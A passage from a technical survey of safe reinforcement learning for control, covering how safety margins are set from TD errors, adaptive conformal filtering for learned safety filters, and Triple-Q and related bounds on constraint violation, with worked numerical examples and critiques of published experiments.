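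The results were better in a second simulation, in which a vehicle had to avoid obstacles while it learned its own dynamics. Only one of ten runs entered an obstacle, by less than 4 cm, whereas all ten did without a margin. The vehicle started at 0.5 m/s, and the controller could assume that doing nothing was safe at first. Starting slowly probably gave the vehicle time to learn before it met serious danger.

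### Small TD errors and large mistakes

The margin can be too small even after many episodes, because TD errors can be smaller than the actual prediction errors. A TD error is the difference between one prediction of the network and a target that contains another prediction of the same network. If both predictions are wrong in the same direction, much of the error cancels.

Let U be the amount by which G underestimates the true danger. For a fixed policy, the TD error is on average

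U(s, a) − γ U(s′, a′)

If G is 10 units too low everywhere and γ = 0.99, the average TD error is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. A margin based on these errors would cover about a hundredth of the true error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that the true error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the average TD error. For γ = 0.99 that is 100 times, so this example is the worst case.

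Charging a battery is a less extreme case because it ends. At the last step, the target contains no further prediction, so any error in the network's prediction there shows up in the TD error. But small errors at earlier steps can add up. If the TD error is 0.01 at each of 100 steps and there is no discounting, the prediction at the first step is 1 unit too low.

The minimum in Kandel and Moura's target makes such an error more likely, because taking a minimum over noisy predictions makes the future look safer than it is. Training then carries this bias into the prediction for the previous step. Once both predictions share the bias, most of it no longer appears in the TD error.

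Missing data can hide an error completely. If the data include a step to a new state but nothing that happened afterwards, the network can give that state any value and the TD error of the step before can still be zero. Such gaps are likely when exploration avoids apparently unsafe actions, because the data then don't include the results of those actions. This is less of a problem while the controller continues to avoid them, but it becomes important when the margin shrinks and some of them start to count as feasible.

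Fujimoto and colleagues found the same mismatch in standard benchmark tasks. They trained value networks on a million steps collected by the policy they were evaluating. A method that directly minimised the squared TD errors had the smallest TD errors, but its predictions were less accurate than those of a method that held its targets fixed during each update. Q-learning usually resembles the second method, so its predictions may be quite good, but the size of its TD errors is still a poor guide to their accuracy.

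Kandel and colleagues used a better measure for their 2021 controller. They first trained a network on simulated charging runs from a very detailed battery model, then compared its predictions with the true constraint values in held-out test data. These differences are actual prediction errors, and nothing in them cancels. The voltage they constrained had to stay above zero to prevent lithium metal from forming on the electrode, and the test errors led to a margin of 0.02 V.

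Without the margin, the controller broke this limit by up to 0.0082 V. With it, the controller stayed within the limit throughout, but the charge took 34.1 minutes instead of 32.4. According to Kandel, the controller crossed the tightened limit, so the margin absorbed an error that would otherwise have caused a violation, as the false boundary is intended to do. However, this result comes from a single charge, and the margin was computed beforehand from test data, which a controller that learns from scratch doesn't have.

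### Errors that keep changing

Kandel and colleagues state that the formula for the radius assumes the errors are independent and come from one fixed distribution. This is a plausible approximation for Duan and colleagues' forecasts, because how an operator runs the grid doesn't affect the weather. But a learner's errors depend on its own networks and actions.

Consecutive steps of a battery charge are very similar, so their TD errors are too. If 100 errors contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the radius should be about three times as large as for 100 independent errors. The error distribution also shifts whenever the network or the policy changes. In particular, the controller tends to pick actions whose danger the network underestimates, while past errors may have come from safer actions.

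Kandel shows such a shift for the 2021 controller, whose errors on the final charging profile had a different distribution from those on the test data. The Wasserstein ball can absorb a small shift because it also contains distributions other than the observed one. But its radius accounts only for the limited sample, so the ball shrinks as the learner collects more errors, even if the shift does not. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) applies a related idea to a different problem, disturbances in the environment itself.

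A single margin for all states can also be too small near the limit and too large elsewhere. Suppose the learner spends 10% of its steps close to the limit, where its predictions are much less accurate. A margin that covers 98% of all errors would fail to cover 20% of the errors near the limit if the uncovered 2% all occurred there. In the other 90% of steps, the margin would be larger than necessary. Mowbray and colleagues' margins avoid this by growing where the model is uncertain, but they require a model that can estimate its own uncertainty.

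Noise can also keep the margin from shrinking to zero. Even if G predicts the average danger perfectly, random disturbances and sensor errors keep producing TD errors. Kandel and Moura describe the corresponding limit for a simple linear model, whose errors eventually consist only of measurement noise. Some permanent margin is appropriate if the plant itself is random. But if the voltage is steady and only the sensor fluctuates, the controller permanently slows charging just to guard against measurement error.

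Kandel and Moura call the guarantees of their Q-learning method "idealistic", and their paper on MPC describes guarantees in reinforcement learning as an open challenge. Kandel and colleagues also admit that prediction errors can have a deterministic structure and that they treat the errors as random for convenience. The experiments support the more modest claim that margins based on past errors make learning considerably safer.

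The margin also responds only indirectly to actual violations. When the voltage exceeds its limit, the algorithm records one more TD error, which may be small if G predicted the excess. With the range formula, even an error of ten standard deviations, added to 10,000 others, increases the margin by only about 0.5%.

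## Adjusting the margin after each observed error

Adaptive conformal inference enlarges the margin after each error and shrinks it slightly after each correct prediction. This lets a controller respond quickly to conditions it never trained on, but the method guarantees only the long-run error rate.

### From past errors to a margin

Conformal prediction turns a list of past prediction errors into a margin. Suppose a model of the heated tank has made 99 predictions, and the designer wants the next temperature to exceed its prediction by more than the margin only 5% of the time. The designer sorts the 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest as the margin. If the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely, its rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The new error therefore has a 5% chance of exceeding the margin,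 whatever the distribution of the errors. Unlike a Wasserstein margin, this one doesn't require the designer to choose a radius.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that with exchangeable data, errors at different steps are independent, so they cluster no more than they would by chance. But a controller's errors aren't exchangeable, because each action affects the next state and consecutive states are alike. For arbitrary sequences, *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that the usual guarantee for each step is impossible, and aims for one that holds on average over time.

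Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, achieve such an average with a one-line rule:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate per step, which is different from ω, the allowed share of bad runs. The indicator errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size. The margin is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the past errors, so a lower αₜ gives a larger margin.

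Suppose α and λ are both 0.05 and the level starts at 0.05. One error lowers the level by 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, to 0.0025. The margin then rises from the 95% quantile of past errors to the 99.75% quantile. With fewer than about 400 past errors, that quantile does not exist, and the rule makes the margin infinite. Each correct step raises the level by 0.0025, so 19 correct steps return it to 0.05. That makes one error in 20 steps, which is the target rate of 5%.

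The long-run guarantee follows from this bookkeeping. Once the level is below zero, the margin is infinite, so the next step can't be an error and the level rises again. A similar argument keeps it from rising far above 1. Since the level can't drift away, the errors can't drift far from their target either. After T steps,

|error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (Tλ)

In the example, the right-hand side is 1/50 after 1,000 steps, so the error rate is within 2 percentage points of 5%. After 100 steps, it is only guaranteed to be within 20 points. The upper limit on the error rate is tighter than the formula suggests. The level starts at 0.05 and can't fall below −0.0475, so at most 51 errors can occur in the first 1,000 steps.

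The designer still has to choose the step size λ. A larger step size adapts the margin faster but makes it swing more. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict the volatility of 12 stocks with a target error rate of 10%. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed level failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive rule stayed close to the target error rate.

### A worst-case value learned one step at a time

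*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the rule to a controller that has finished training. Its method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering, combines a task policy that pursues the goal, a safety Q-function that predicts how close the system will come to an obstacle, and a backup policy that takes the action with the highest safety value. A positive safety value means safe, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' convention.

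Like Pan and colleagues' oracle value, the safety Q-function estimates the worst value still to come, but it learns from single steps instead of finished runs. Its target is

R = (1 − γ) l + γ min( l, max Q(s′, a′) )

where l is the present distance to the nearest obstacle and the maximum runs over the next actions. The minimum picks the worse of the present distance and the best worst case attainable from the next state.

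Without discounting (γ = 1), training could leave wrong predictions uncorrected. If a car always stays 2 m from the nearest obstacle but the network predicts −5 everywhere, every target is also −5, so the predictions don't change. With γ = 0.98, the value Huriot and colleagues use, the target is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (−5) = −4.86, and repeated updates bring the prediction up to 2. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this discounted target to Fisac and others in 2019.

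The discount also changes what the value means. Suppose the heated tank is 10 K below its limit for the next five steps and will then unavoidably exceed it by 1 K. The true worst value is −1, but the discounted value is 10 − 11 × 0.98⁵, or about +0.06, so the tank appears safe. Ganai and colleagues call the discounted solution a good approximation, but not the exact safety value. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) notes that the error shrinks as γ approaches 1. However, each update then corrects less of a wrong prediction.

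### The moving threshold

After each step, the filter calculates the target R and compares it with the earlier prediction. The score is

S = max( Q(s, a) − R, 0 )

The score is one-sided because only overestimates of safety are dangerous. The margin q is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of all past scores, and Gibbs and Candès's rule updates αₜ.

The filter aims to keep the value of the next state at or above ε, a small positive number. This holds if R is at least γε + (1 − γ)l. Since R is unknown until the next state arrives, the filter uses the lower bound Q − q in its place. It accepts the task policy's action if

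Q(s, a) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ) l

and otherwise switches to the backup policy. With a distance of 5, a margin of 0.3 and ε = 0.1, an action needs a safety value of about 0.5. A filter with a fixed threshold would accept anything from 0.1 upwards.

At the first step there are no scores, so the margin is zero, and Huriot and colleagues advise starting with a safe action. The margin is then infinite for a few steps, until there are enough scores to calculate a quantile. After that, the margin changes with the observed errors, but the safety Q-function never changes.

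All the adaptation therefore happens at deployment, and the collection of training data had no such protection. For one experiment, Huriot and colleagues collected the data by taking random actions, and for the other they used 2,000 trajectories from a policy they describe as unsafe.

### Two driving experiments

In the first experiment, a simulated car sees its surroundings from above and has to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. Its task policy ignores the obstacles. The safety network trained with constant speed and exact steering, and three of the four tests then disturbed the speed, the steering or both at random. Huriot and colleagues set α = 0.2 and averaged over 16 runs of about 600 steps. "Unsafe" steps are those at which the learned safety value was not above ε = 0.1:

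| Conditions | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Variable speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Variable steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both variable | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

Every run reached the goal five times. The adaptive filter had fewer unsafe steps in all four tests but used the backup policy more often, and more than twice as often under the training conditions. A higher fixed threshold might have achieved some of the same improvement.

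The second experiment is better evidence that the timing of the switches matters. In the CarGoal task from Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard simulated tests, a car drives to a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. Huriot and colleagues ran each policy 25 times for 1,000 steps:

| Policy | Unsafe steps | Backup steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
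| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With α = 0.2, the adaptive filter had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold, while using the backup policy slightly less and reaching slightly more goals. With α = 0.1, it had a seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold. Even then, the lowest safety value in a run averaged −0.06, so the filter did not keep every run in states that the network classified as safe.

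In both experiments, the same network that runs the filter also classifies each step as safe or dangerous. Huriot and colleagues don't report how often the cars hit the obstacles, so the results show only that the filter avoids states the network classifies as dangerous. If the network is wrong about an obstacle, a collision may not appear in these figures.

### What an average over time leaves open

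The theorem guarantees that, over a long enough time, the next safety value falls below the filter's calculated bound in at most a fraction α of steps. This guarantee covers errors in a learned estimate and doesn't give the probability that a run ends in a crash.

The score is also a TD error, counted only in the unsafe direction, so this margin, like Kandel and Moura's, can be too small when the network makes the same mistake about consecutive states. Discounting distorts both the prediction and the target, so this distortion doesn't enlarge the margin.

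When the margin is infinite, the filter switches to the backup policy and counts the step as error-free, however the system behaves. Huriot and colleagues conclude that at least 1 − α of the task policy's steps meet the safety constraint in the long run, but the average they use also includes the backup policy's steps. With α = 0.1 in CarGoal, the task policy acted in about 537 of 1,000 steps. If all 100 permitted errors occurred in those steps, the task policy's error rate would be almost 19%.

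The errors can also come in bursts. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives an extreme example of a method that ignores the data. For a target error rate of 5%, it would use the largest possible margin for 950 steps and none for the next 50. The average could be exactly right with all the errors in those last 50 steps. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, therefore object that a correct long-run error rate doesn't ensure reliable predictions at any particular time.

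The adaptive rule can produce a burst of errors without any such trick. With α = λ = 0.05, the level reaches 1 after 380 steps without an error. If the system then changes so that every new error is larger than all earlier ones, the controller can make more than 20 errors in a row before the margin becomes infinite. The one-sided score can make this worse, because every score is zero while the network underestimates safety, so the level keeps rising. The update rule has no ceiling, so more errors are needed to bring the level back down after a longer period without them.

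A stricter limit on the error count wouldn't prevent this. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies methods that never let the number of errors exceed α times the number of steps so far. For α = 0.05, such a method has to use the largest margin for the first 19 steps. But after 400 steps without an error, it could still make 21 errors in a row.

Tightly controlling the average error rate may even make individual steps less reliable. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that with a constant step size, the error probability keeps fluctuating even if the data come from one fixed distribution. Shrinking the step size over time reduces the fluctuations but slows the response to later changes, which are the reason for adapting the margin.

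Finally, nobody has certified the backup policy. It is the safest policy according to the learned values, which may be wrong in the unfamiliar situations where the filter uses it. If the car is heading for a wall, switching at the right time helps only if the backup policy can still avoid the wall.

Huriot and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the guarantee "soft" and say that their aim is to decide when to hand over to the safest available policy, not to build a perfect filter. They regard early violations as the feedback that makes the filter more cautious. They also note that a negative safety value doesn't mean a crash is inevitable, because the value is only an approximation and the car may still recover. That is true, but for the same reason a positive value doesn't guarantee that the car is safe. Another reply is that the filter can carry its scores from one task to the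 next, so early tasks calibrate it for later ones. That should work for a fleet of warehouse robots where some early mistakes are acceptable, provided the source of the errors stays the same.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, get closer to a guarantee for a whole run. They use conformal prediction to set the switching threshold from the measured safety performance of the learned backup policy. The resulting guarantee covers the complete controller, including its switches, for starting states drawn at random from a known distribution. A joint chance constraint requires this kind of probability.

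### The same rule during learning

A controller can also use the adaptive rule while it learns. In *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025) start with a rough model of a robot and learn a correction to it from experience. A planner proposes an action, and a filter changes it as little as necessary to satisfy a safety condition. The condition uses a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Each step may reduce h by at most a set share of its current value, and the filter adds the conformal margin to the minimum h required at the next step. If h is 0.5 and the permitted share is 70%, the model has to predict a next value of at least 0.15 plus the margin.

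The scores here are better than those in Adaptive Conformal Filtering. After each step, the learner observes the new state and calculates the true value of h, so the score is a prediction error rather than the difference between two predictions.

The 2025 experiments simulated a mobile robot and a pendulum. In ten learning processes of 50 episodes each, neither system left its safe region. This is a good result for a learner in training, although it depends on a set of safe data collected in advance. With only ten processes tested, up to 26% of learning processes could still contain a violation, at 95% confidence.

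Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, ran a larger test with α = 0.02. They repeated the training 100 times on a cart balancing a pole and 100 times on a quadrotor, and counted an experiment as safe only if h stayed positive in every training episode:

| Method | Cart and pole, safe experiments | Quadrotor, safe experiments |
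|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier constraint without a margin | 19% | 0% |
| Barrier constraint with adaptive margin | 100% | 98% |

The last two rows differ only in the margin, so they provide the direct comparison that Kandel and Moura's Q-learning experiment lacked. They also cover all of training. Without a margin, most violations were small (the lowest h averaged −0.013 for the cart), so a modest margin was enough to prevent them.

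The 98% applies to entire training processes and the 2% target to single steps, so the two figures are not directly comparable. With two failures in 100 training processes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence.

Both papers also state a theorem that guarantees a safety probability of 1 − α at each step. The theorem relies on ordinary conformal prediction, which assumes exchangeable errors, and both papers say this assumption is easily violated in this setting. The adaptive rule by itself guarantees that probability only on average across steps. The text of the 2026 version also gets one effect backwards, because raising the level makes the prediction region smaller, not larger.

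Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, adjust the margin for a controller that plans ten steps ahead. The margin must hold for all ten steps, and they write that earlier conformal methods in safe control covered only one. Their method keeps ten thresholds and updates them in turn, each after the stretch it predicted is over. The long-run guarantee then applies to whole planning periods, provided that a safe action always exists and the disturbance changes no faster than a known rate.

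They tested it on a simulated quadrotor whose neural network kept learning about the wind in flight. The margin covered the true disturbance 98.77% of the time, against a target of 90%, and the quadrotor passed through a narrow gap between obstacles. When they switched off the learning, the margin grew and the quadrotor could no longer get through. But the flight was planned to last five seconds, with 20 decisions per second. Each threshold therefore had only about ten updates, and a long-run guarantee implies very little about so short a flight.

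### Tightening the limit before errors occur

All these methods have to observe an error before they enlarge the margin. If traffic suddenly becomes denser, a car may have an accident before its margin is large enough. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes tightening the limit as soon as a forecast shows the environment changing faster than the learner can safely adapt.

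One network summarises recent driving as a point in an abstract space, and another predicts where this point will be ten updates later. The predicted distance, A, measures the coming change. The learner's capacity, C, is a high quantile of the changes after which it returned to an acceptable violation rate during training. The limit on an action's predicted risk is then

limit = normal limit − k × max(0, A/C − 1)

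where k sets the strength of the tightening. If the normal limit is 0.5, k is 0.2 and the predicted change is one and a half times the capacity, the limit falls to 0.4. A shield replaces any action above the limit. The full method also subtracts a risk penalty from the reward whenever A exceeds C.

Tomashevskiy trained a deep Q-learning controller to merge into simulated traffic that kept switching between regimes. The table shows the share of steps with a violation, averaged over ten training runs:

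| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.084 |
| Reward penalty only | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Shield only | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| Both | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.054 |

The full method cut violations after a switch by about a third, but the shield alone did better on the other two measures. In the first column, the difference between the full method and the shield alone is also smaller than the uncertainty in the results.

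The experiment probably doesn't test the forecasts at all. The traffic regime had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so the 1,000 steps after one switch contained about 500 others. The "early" and "late" periods are therefore nearly the same, and ordinary Q-learning had almost identical violation rates in both. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows overlap with other switches and that the evaluation lacks a full analysis of driving performance. No variant used a shield without the forecast, so the improvement may come simply from blocking risky actions. A fairer test would have long stable periods between switches and compare the forecast-based limit with a constant one that blocks just as many actions.

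## Margins that come with a proof: Triple-Q and later results

Adaptive conformal methods enlarge the margin after prediction errors, and their guarantees concern the rate of those errors. Other research proves bounds on the total constraint violation over all episodes of learning. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced Triple-Q, a constrained Q-learning algorithm that sets its margin by a formula. Triple-Q is model-free, meaning it learns values directly without estimating the probabilities of the next state, and it needs no simulator. *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) had already proved that a model-free learner's total violation can grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Triple-Q reduces that total to zero if the run is long enough.

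### Two Q-functions and a queue

Triple-Q works with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes. Each step brings a reward and a utility, both between 0 and 1, and more utility means more safety. The constraint requires the expected total utility of an episode to be at least ρ. Suppose the heated tank runs for ten steps and earns a utility of 1 for each step within its temperature limit. With ρ = 9, batches must spend an average of at least nine of their ten steps within the limit.

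The algorithm learns a reward Q-function Q and a constraint Q-function C, which estimates the utility still to come. A high C therefore means safe, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' constraint function. The third part is a virtual queue Z, a single number that grows when the controller falls short of the constraint. At each step, the controller takes the action with the largest

Q(s, a) + (Z/η) C(s, a), where η = K^0.2

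The longer the queue, the more the constraint counts. Triple-Q updates the queue once per frame, a block of K^0.6 episodes:

Z ← max(0, Z + ρ + b − C̄)

C̄ is the average estimated utility per episode in the frame, and b is the margin. The name comes from the theory of networks, where jobs arrive at a queue and leave it. Here ρ + b is the amount that arrives, C̄ is the amount that leaves, and Z is the backlog.

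With K = 100,000, η is 10 and there are 100 frames of 1,000 episodes. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the queue is 2 and the last frame averaged 7.9 steps within the limit. The queue rises to 2 + 9.5 − 7.9 = 3.6, so the weight on C rises from 0.2 to 0.36. At the old weight, a hot setting with Q = 5 and C = 8 scores 6.60, and a cooler one with Q = 4.5 and C = 9.8 scores 6.46. At the new weight, the cooler setting scores higher, with 8.03 against 7.88.

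The queue changes slowly because the Q-functions need time to learn the values for each weight. According to Wei and colleagues, updating it too often can make the algorithm diverge, while updating it too rarely leads to large losses and violations. The algorithm also resets its learning rates at every frame so that old experience doesn't slow the new estimates. Its targets use the value of the action the controller takes next, not the maximum used in ordinary Q-learning, because a controller that gives up some reward for safety won't reach that maximum.

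Triple-Q explores without taking random actions. It starts both Q-functions at H, the highest possible total, and adds to each update a bonus that shrinks as the controller revisits the same state and action. Untried actions therefore look as profitable and as safe as possible, and the controller tries them. This makes exploration efficient, but a setting that overheats the tank also has a C of 10, the safest possible estimate, until the controller has used it.

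### Why the total shortfall reaches zero

The proof starts from the queue update. In any frame, the queue grows by at least ρ + b − C̄, so the estimated shortfall ρ − C̄ is at most the growth of the queue minus b. Adding this up over all frames, and allowing for errors in C, gives

total shortfall ≤ K^0.6 × final queue + estimation error − K × b

All three terms on the right are of order K^0.8. The queue stays at around K^0.2, because a long queue makes the constraint dominate the choice of action, and the controller then earns more utility than ρ + b. For this, the proof needs Slater's condition, which says that some policy beats the constraint by a slack δ. The estimation error comes mostly from the bonuses, which make actions look safer than they are. The margin has to outweigh both of these terms, and Wei and colleagues choose it accordingly:

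b = 8 √(S A H⁶ L³) / K^0.2, with L = 128 ln(K √(2SAH))

The queue is pessimistic because its update adds b to the estimated shortfall for every episode. Over a long run, these additions exceed the total error, so the expected total shortfall is zero or less. With high probability, the total shortfall in a single run of the algorithm is also zero or less.

The margin stays constant during a run because the formula sets it from the planned number of episodes. A run 32 times as long has about half the margin. The margin needs no hand-tuning once S, A, H and K are known, but it isn't self-tuned in the sense of the earlier methods, because good predictions don't reduce it.

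The regret is at most about (13/δ) H⁴ √(S A L³) K^0.8, so the average loss per episode also falls as K^−0.2. Of the 13 in this bound, 8 comes from the reward the controller loses by aiming for ρ + b.

### A proof that needs 10⁵⁶ episodes

The theorem holds only if

K ≥ (16 √(S A H⁶ L³) / δ)⁵

which is the same as requiring the margin to be at most half the slack. Suppose the tank has 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. With ρ = 9, the slack is 1 if some policy never overheats. Then √(SAH⁶) is about 6,325, and even with L = 1 the condition would call for 10²⁵ episodes. But L grows with K and comes to about 17,000, which raises the requirement to about 6 × 10⁵⁶. A computer that had simulated a billion episodes per second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶.

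After all those episodes, the regret bound would still allow an average loss of 8.1 per episode, when the highest possible reward is 10. Lowering the allowed average loss to 1 would take over 60,000 times as many episodes.

At realistic scales, the formula gives absurd margins. For the tank's 100,000 episodes, b is about 420 million, on a total that can't exceed 10. The queue would grow by hundreds of millions in every frame and the reward would cease to matter. (The margin of 0.5 in the example above was invented.)

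The algorithm itself does not necessarily need 10⁵⁶ episodes. Proofs like this one add up worst cases, and their constants are not optimized. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, Triple-Q learned in a reasonable time, almost certainly with a far smaller margin than the formula's.

The first test of Triple-Q was on a grid world in which an agent has to reach a destination quickly. Each obstacle the agent hits adds a cost of 1, and the limit is 6. In results averaged over five trials, Triple-Q took about 20,000 episodes to learn a good policy that met the constraint. It performed about as well when the Q-functions were frozen and only the queue kept changing.

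Deep Triple-Q, a version with neural networks, steered a simulated point around hazards in a continuous space, with an expected total of at most 15 steps in the hazards. It learned a safe policy with a high reward in about 0.45 million training steps, compared with 4.5 million for WCSAC, another constrained method.

The experiments therefore support the design by showing that a slowly changing queue can quickly balance reward against a constraint. They don't test the theorem, which doesn't cover neural networks or runs of this length. The costs are also averages, so they don't show how often single episodes went over the limit.

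### Four episodes that add up to zero

Even where the theorem applies, zero cumulative violation allows unsafe episodes. Suppose the tank's policy changes after the first of four episodes:

| Episode | Expected steps within the limit | Shortfall against 9 | Shortfall if safe episodes don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | 3 |

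The first policy keeps the tank too hot for four steps in ten, but the next three make up for it. A learner would probably also fall short early and make up for it later, because it knows least at the start. The theorem also bounds only the total violation after all K episodes, so it doesn't guarantee zero violation if an operator stops the run early.

The constraint also applies only to an expected total. A policy that overheats one batch in ten from start to finish, and never overheats the others, still averages nine good steps per batch, so it has no shortfall.

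Triple-Q also does not produce a single final policy. Wei and colleagues suggest storing all K policies and drawing one at random for each new episode. In the example, this mixture meets the constraint exactly, but it runs the first policy in a quarter of all batches. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) object that guarantees that let violations in some episodes cancel against slack in others make the final mixture safe but leave the learning process unsafe.

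Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024), two of whom helped design Triple-Q, note in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* that the mixture may be far from optimal in any one episode. Their algorithm, PRI, returns a single policy. It uses the fact that, with one constraint, some optimal policy chooses randomly in at most one state at one step. For the tank, that is at most one of 100 state-step pairs. PRI runs Triple-Q with and without each action, removes the actions it doesn't need, and then learns how to mix the few policies that remain.

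PRI's margin is (ln K)²/√K, or about 0.19 for a million episodes, compared with 330 million from Triple-Q's formula. PRI's regret is of order H√K, again with zero cumulative violation. But the proof covers only "well-separated" problems, presumably because PRI can't detect that an action is necessary unless removing it noticeably lowers the reward. The proof is also mainly relevant to very long runs. With K at a million, each trial in the first phase lasts only about 32 episodes, and the whole phase could take 1.4 million episodes on the tank problem, more than the million in each later phase.

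### Bounds without cancellation

A stricter measure adds up only the positive shortfalls, as in the last column of the table. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) drew this distinction, and later papers call the stricter total "hard" or "strong" violation.

Triple-Q's argument fails under this measure because a sum of margins can no longer offset a sum of errors, as Zuo, Wang and He (2026) point out in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. Suppose the errors in four episodes are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A constant margin of 1.25 has the same total, 5, but the first episode still falls short by 1.75, and the later surpluses don't count. The margin has to cover the error in each episode, so it should start large and shrink no faster than the errors. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm has such a margin, but it learns a model of the system.

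Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024), in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, proved the first such result for a model-free method. Their bounds on regret and hard violation are both of order √(d³H⁴K), where d is the number of features that describe a state and action. Their algorithm searches for the right weight on the constraint within every episode, whereas Triple-Q changes its weight only after a whole frame, which may include many bad episodes.

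*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, October 2026) calls that algorithm computationally inefficient and presents a faster one. The faster algorithm's regret and hard violation also grow only as √K, and the proof doesn't need Slater's condition. Among the efficient methods the paper compares, the best earlier bound without that condition grew as K^0.75. The reward and the constraint may change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as some policy satisfies all the constraints.

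Their queue grows by the estimated violation when that is positive and does not grow when it is negative, so a very safe episode cannot cancel out a later unsafe one. A small correction, subtracted after every episode, keeps the queue from growing indefinitely. The algorithm has no margin in the sense of a tightened limit.

These proofs rely on strong assumptions. Rewards, constraints and transition probabilities must be linear in features the designer knows in advance. Yu, Wei and Lee also assume that the learner sees the complete reward and constraint functions after each episode, including for actions it didn't take. That is reasonable for a tank, whose operator knows which temperatures are too high, but less so for a system whose dangers are discovered only through accidents. They say a modified version of their algorithm can handle constraints the learner observes only along its own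 path, as long as those constraints don't change arbitrarily.

Under a bound of order √K, the average violation per episode shrinks, but the total can still grow tenfold for every hundredfold increase in episodes. With one feature for each of the tank's 40 combinations of state and action, Yu, Wei and Lee's bound is so loose that the tank could overheat at every step of every episode without exceeding it, until about 100 million episodes. That figure leaves out the constants and logarithms, which would raise it.

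*Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* introduces another model-free algorithm, APMPO, and also bounds regret and violation without letting errors in different episodes cancel out. The bounds are close to the best possible rate if Slater's condition holds, and they still grow more slowly than K if it fails.

"Hard" violation still uses the expected total under each episode's policy, so the policy that ruins one batch in ten has a hard violation of zero.

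The constraint has to apply to every action to rule out this kind of averaging too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) studies such constraints for a learner that knows no safe actions in advance. Its algorithm, LSVI-AE, keeps the total violation to order H√(dK) when costs are linear, and the paper proves a lower bound that matches this growth in K. The lower bound formalizes Kandel and Moura's chicken-and-egg problem by showing that, in the worst case, a learner that starts without knowing what is safe can't learn well without its total violation growing.

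*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* comes closest to the ideal because, with high probability, its learner never violates a constraint during learning. Such a learner must start with some knowledge of what is safe. This guarantee comes with a regret bound that grows as the safety threshold shrinks.

### Recent theory of chance constraints

The tank's operator would rather limit the probability of a bad batch than an expected total. Two papers from 2026 address this requirement, but neither paper's method protects the system while the controller learns.

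In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (June 2026), Schmid, Miller and colleagues question what a controller should optimise under a joint chance constraint. The usual objective is the expected cost of all runs, including the failed ones. If failed runs have a low cost, this objective favours a controller that fails deliberately as often as the constraint allows.

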